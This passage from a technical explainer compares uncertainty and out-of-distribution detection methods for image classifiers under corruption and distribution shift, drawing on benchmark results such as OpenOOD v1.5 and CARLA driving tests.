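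They trained 50-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on the corrupted versions. For each corruption, they pooled the clean photos with all five severities and computed the error AUROC, then averaged over the corruptions. They also tested semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. One test set applied the same 15 corruptions to photos from Cityscapes, a collection of real street scenes. For the other, they rendered scenes in the driving simulator CARLA. The sun was directly overhead in the training scenes, but in the test scenes it sank gradually to 5 degrees below the horizon, and rain increased in four steps.

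| Signal | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Corrupted street photos | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Feature density, with reconstruction | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

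If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, these figures translate into shares of mistakes caught. A reviewer who accepts having 20% of the correct answers flagged in CIFAR-10-C would catch about 77% of the mistakes with dropout, 70% with SNGP, 60% with softmax entropy and 42% with DDU's density. In simulated driving, the density would catch only about 17%, fewer than the 20% that random flagging would catch. Postels and colleagues report a second measure of how well each method orders the predictions, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. In simulated driving it was 0.818 for softmax entropy, 0.813 for SNGP and −0.038 for DDU.

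SNGP was the only single-network method that did clearly better than softmax entropy on the first three tests. Postels and colleagues write that it did so consistently, but the two tied in simulated driving, where SNGP scored 0.853 and softmax entropy 0.854. SNGP's advantage on CIFAR-10 is also hard to attribute to distance preservation, because the best cap on the weights in their search was 7, which is far too loose to guarantee it. SNGP was also more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 photos, at 90.3% against 88.2%, so the two networks weren't making the same mistakes.

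Testing DDU's density alone is a little unfair, since the full method also uses softmax entropy. But the result matters to anyone who plans to use feature distance as a general sign that an answer is wrong.

### Why location in feature space is a poor guide to mistakes

A density or distance score depends only on where a photo's features lie, and Postels and colleagues argue that features contain much information unrelated to whether the network's answer is right. For example, a network might have two features. The first separates cats, centred at 2, from dogs, centred at −2. The second reflects brightness and is centred at 0 for both classes. Within each class, both features have a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common.

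A cat photographed at dusk has features (2, 5). Its squared Mahalanobis distance to the cat average is 25, which is highly unusual, but its first feature is typical of a cat, and the probability of "cat" computed from that feature is 0.9997. An ambiguous photo taken in normal light has features (0.1, 0). Its squared distance is 3.6, which is unremarkable, but its probability of "cat" is only 0.60. If photos are selected for review by distance, the reviewer gets the dusk photo and not the ambiguous one. Softmax entropy ranks them correctly because it is higher for the ambiguous photo.

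Corruption can also cause mistakes that can't be detected from either distance or confidence. If blur moves a dog photo's features from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), the middle of the cat cluster, the photo is close to the training data and the classifier labels it a cat with high confidence.

Pooling clean and corrupted photos should have helped the density score, since mistakes concentrate among the corrupted photos. Suppose half of the photos are clean, with 10% mistakes, and half are corrupted, with 50% mistakes. A signal that perfectly separated the two halves but ranked photos at random within each would reach an error AUROC of 0.74. DDU's density stayed below that on both CIFAR tests, although the actual mix of mistakes there was different. To do much better than 0.74 in the example, a signal must also separate right from wrong answers among photos with the same amount of corruption, which requires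 taking the competing classes into account.

Postels and colleagues note that SNGP was the only single-network method in their comparison to derive its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities. They advise against relying only on feature distance or density when the uncertainty score has to reflect how likely the classifier is to be wrong.

### Full-spectrum detection

New classes and corruptions also occur together. A camera trap may photograph a fox, a known class, in fog and an unknown animal in sunshine, and an alarm for new species should go off only for the second. *Full-spectrum* OOD detection tests whether a detector can separate new classes from all photos of known classes, including shifted ones.

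Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, built such a test for ImageNet. Besides the clean test photos, the known classes include three kinds of shifted photo:

- 10,000 photos sampled evenly from the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C
- ImageNet-R, which has drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes
- all of ImageNet-V2

The table shows the OOD AUROC on new classes similar to ImageNet's for a 50-layer residual network. SHE compares a photo's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class, so it is related to the distance scores. MOS is a training method that groups the classes.

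| Method | Known classes clean | Shifted photos included |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.760 | 0.608 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 |
| Gradient size | 0.730 | 0.627 |
| MOS | 0.729 | 0.662 |

Most methods lost more than ten percentage points, and MOS lost the least. The drop on the shifted photos alone is larger than these averages show. If half of the known-class photos are shifted and the clean half has an AUROC of 0.760, an overall AUROC of 0.608 means that the shifted half has an AUROC of 0.456. Softmax confidence would then rank a shifted photo of a known class as more foreign than a clean photo of a new class more often than not. *ImageNet-OOD* found the same pattern with all the detectors it tested, which reacted more strongly to ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R than to new classes.

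Detectors may flag corrupted images partly because of how researchers chose their test sets. Zhang and colleagues excluded two older sets of photos unlike the training data because obvious artefacts made them trivial to detect. A detector tuned on such sets scores well by responding to image quality, and then flags blurry photos of familiar things.

AugMix helped here too, especially with the feature-based score, SHE. Softmax confidence scored 0.608 without AugMix and 0.631 with it, while SHE rose from 0.612 to 0.697, the best result on this test at the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training photos make a network rely less on features that happen to go with a label, such as fine high-frequency patterns, so foreign photos with the same patterns activate it less. AugMix made almost no difference on plainly different foreign photos, for which SHE scored 0.830 without it and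 0.831 with it.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a detector shouldn't flag shifted photos of known classes. A person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't mark a blurry dog as unknown, and flagging it wastes the classifier's ability to handle such photos. Their formal definition doesn't quite fit this view. It counts a source as out-of-distribution (OOD) if almost all of its inputs fall where the training source has almost no probability, and very blurry dogs meet that condition as well as cars do. The blurry dog counts as known because Zhang and colleagues chose to judge by label, and an engineer may reasonably choose differently for a medical scanner.

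Shifted photos also make it harder to recognise mistakes. With an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, *TrustLoRA* found that shifts blurred the separation between right and wrong answers within the known classes, and between known and new classes. The extra alarms from a cut-off set on clean photos therefore won't single out mistakes as well as before.

### Newer networks and natural shifts

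Most of these figures date from 2021 to 2023 and come from residual networks, so the ranking of scores may not hold for newer designs. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that the plain Mahalanobis distance detected new classes less well than softmax confidence on a residual network, but better on a vision transformer. The pretrained models that Zhang and colleagues tried also did better under shift. A simple classifier on DINOv2's features beat an ordinary ImageNet transformer of the same size in every comparison, with and without shifted photos. CLIP was much better at detecting plainly different photos, but not clearly better on similar classes.

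In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) measured how distinct the known classes remain inside a network when the input images are renditions. For each class, they recorded how often each connection in a layer made a large contribution, then compared these patterns between classes using a divergence that is zero for identical patterns.

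| Network | ImageNet photos | Renditions (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 0.121 | 0.034 |

The classes became much less distinct in all three networks, including the transformer. Some of the drop may come from using 200 classes instead of 1,000. Renditions of a class also stayed fairly close to its ordinary photos. If features behave similarly, a distance-based detector could miss renditions that are hard to classify, because they might not be far from the training data. Khaitan and Banerjee present their measure as a way to diagnose a network, not as a detector.

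Moving to a new hospital, camera or group of users shifts the data in a different way from adding noise, and a method that helps with one kind of shift can fail on the other. Salvador and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which researchers recomputed a network's batch normalisation constants from a sample of the new, unlabelled photos. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C but lowered it on ImageNet-V2.

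Recent tests of distance on natural shifts, covered in the section on thresholds, gave mixed results. In Heng and Soh's tests, plain Mahalanobis distance was worse than softmax confidence at ranking mistakes. Refusing photos with few training neighbours helped Kazanskii and Kasianov on ImageNet-V2. The guard for mouse livers raised false alarms on healthy tissue.

Because the evidence is so varied, a small labelled sample from the new site is more useful than a benchmark score. If a classifier is about 80% accurate there, 400 labelled photos measure its accuracy to within about 2 percentage points (one standard error). They also contain about 80 mistakes, enough to roughly estimate the error AUROC of both the softmax score and the distance score. If the distance score's AUROC is near 0.5 on that sample, its alarms there mostly reflect the change of camera.
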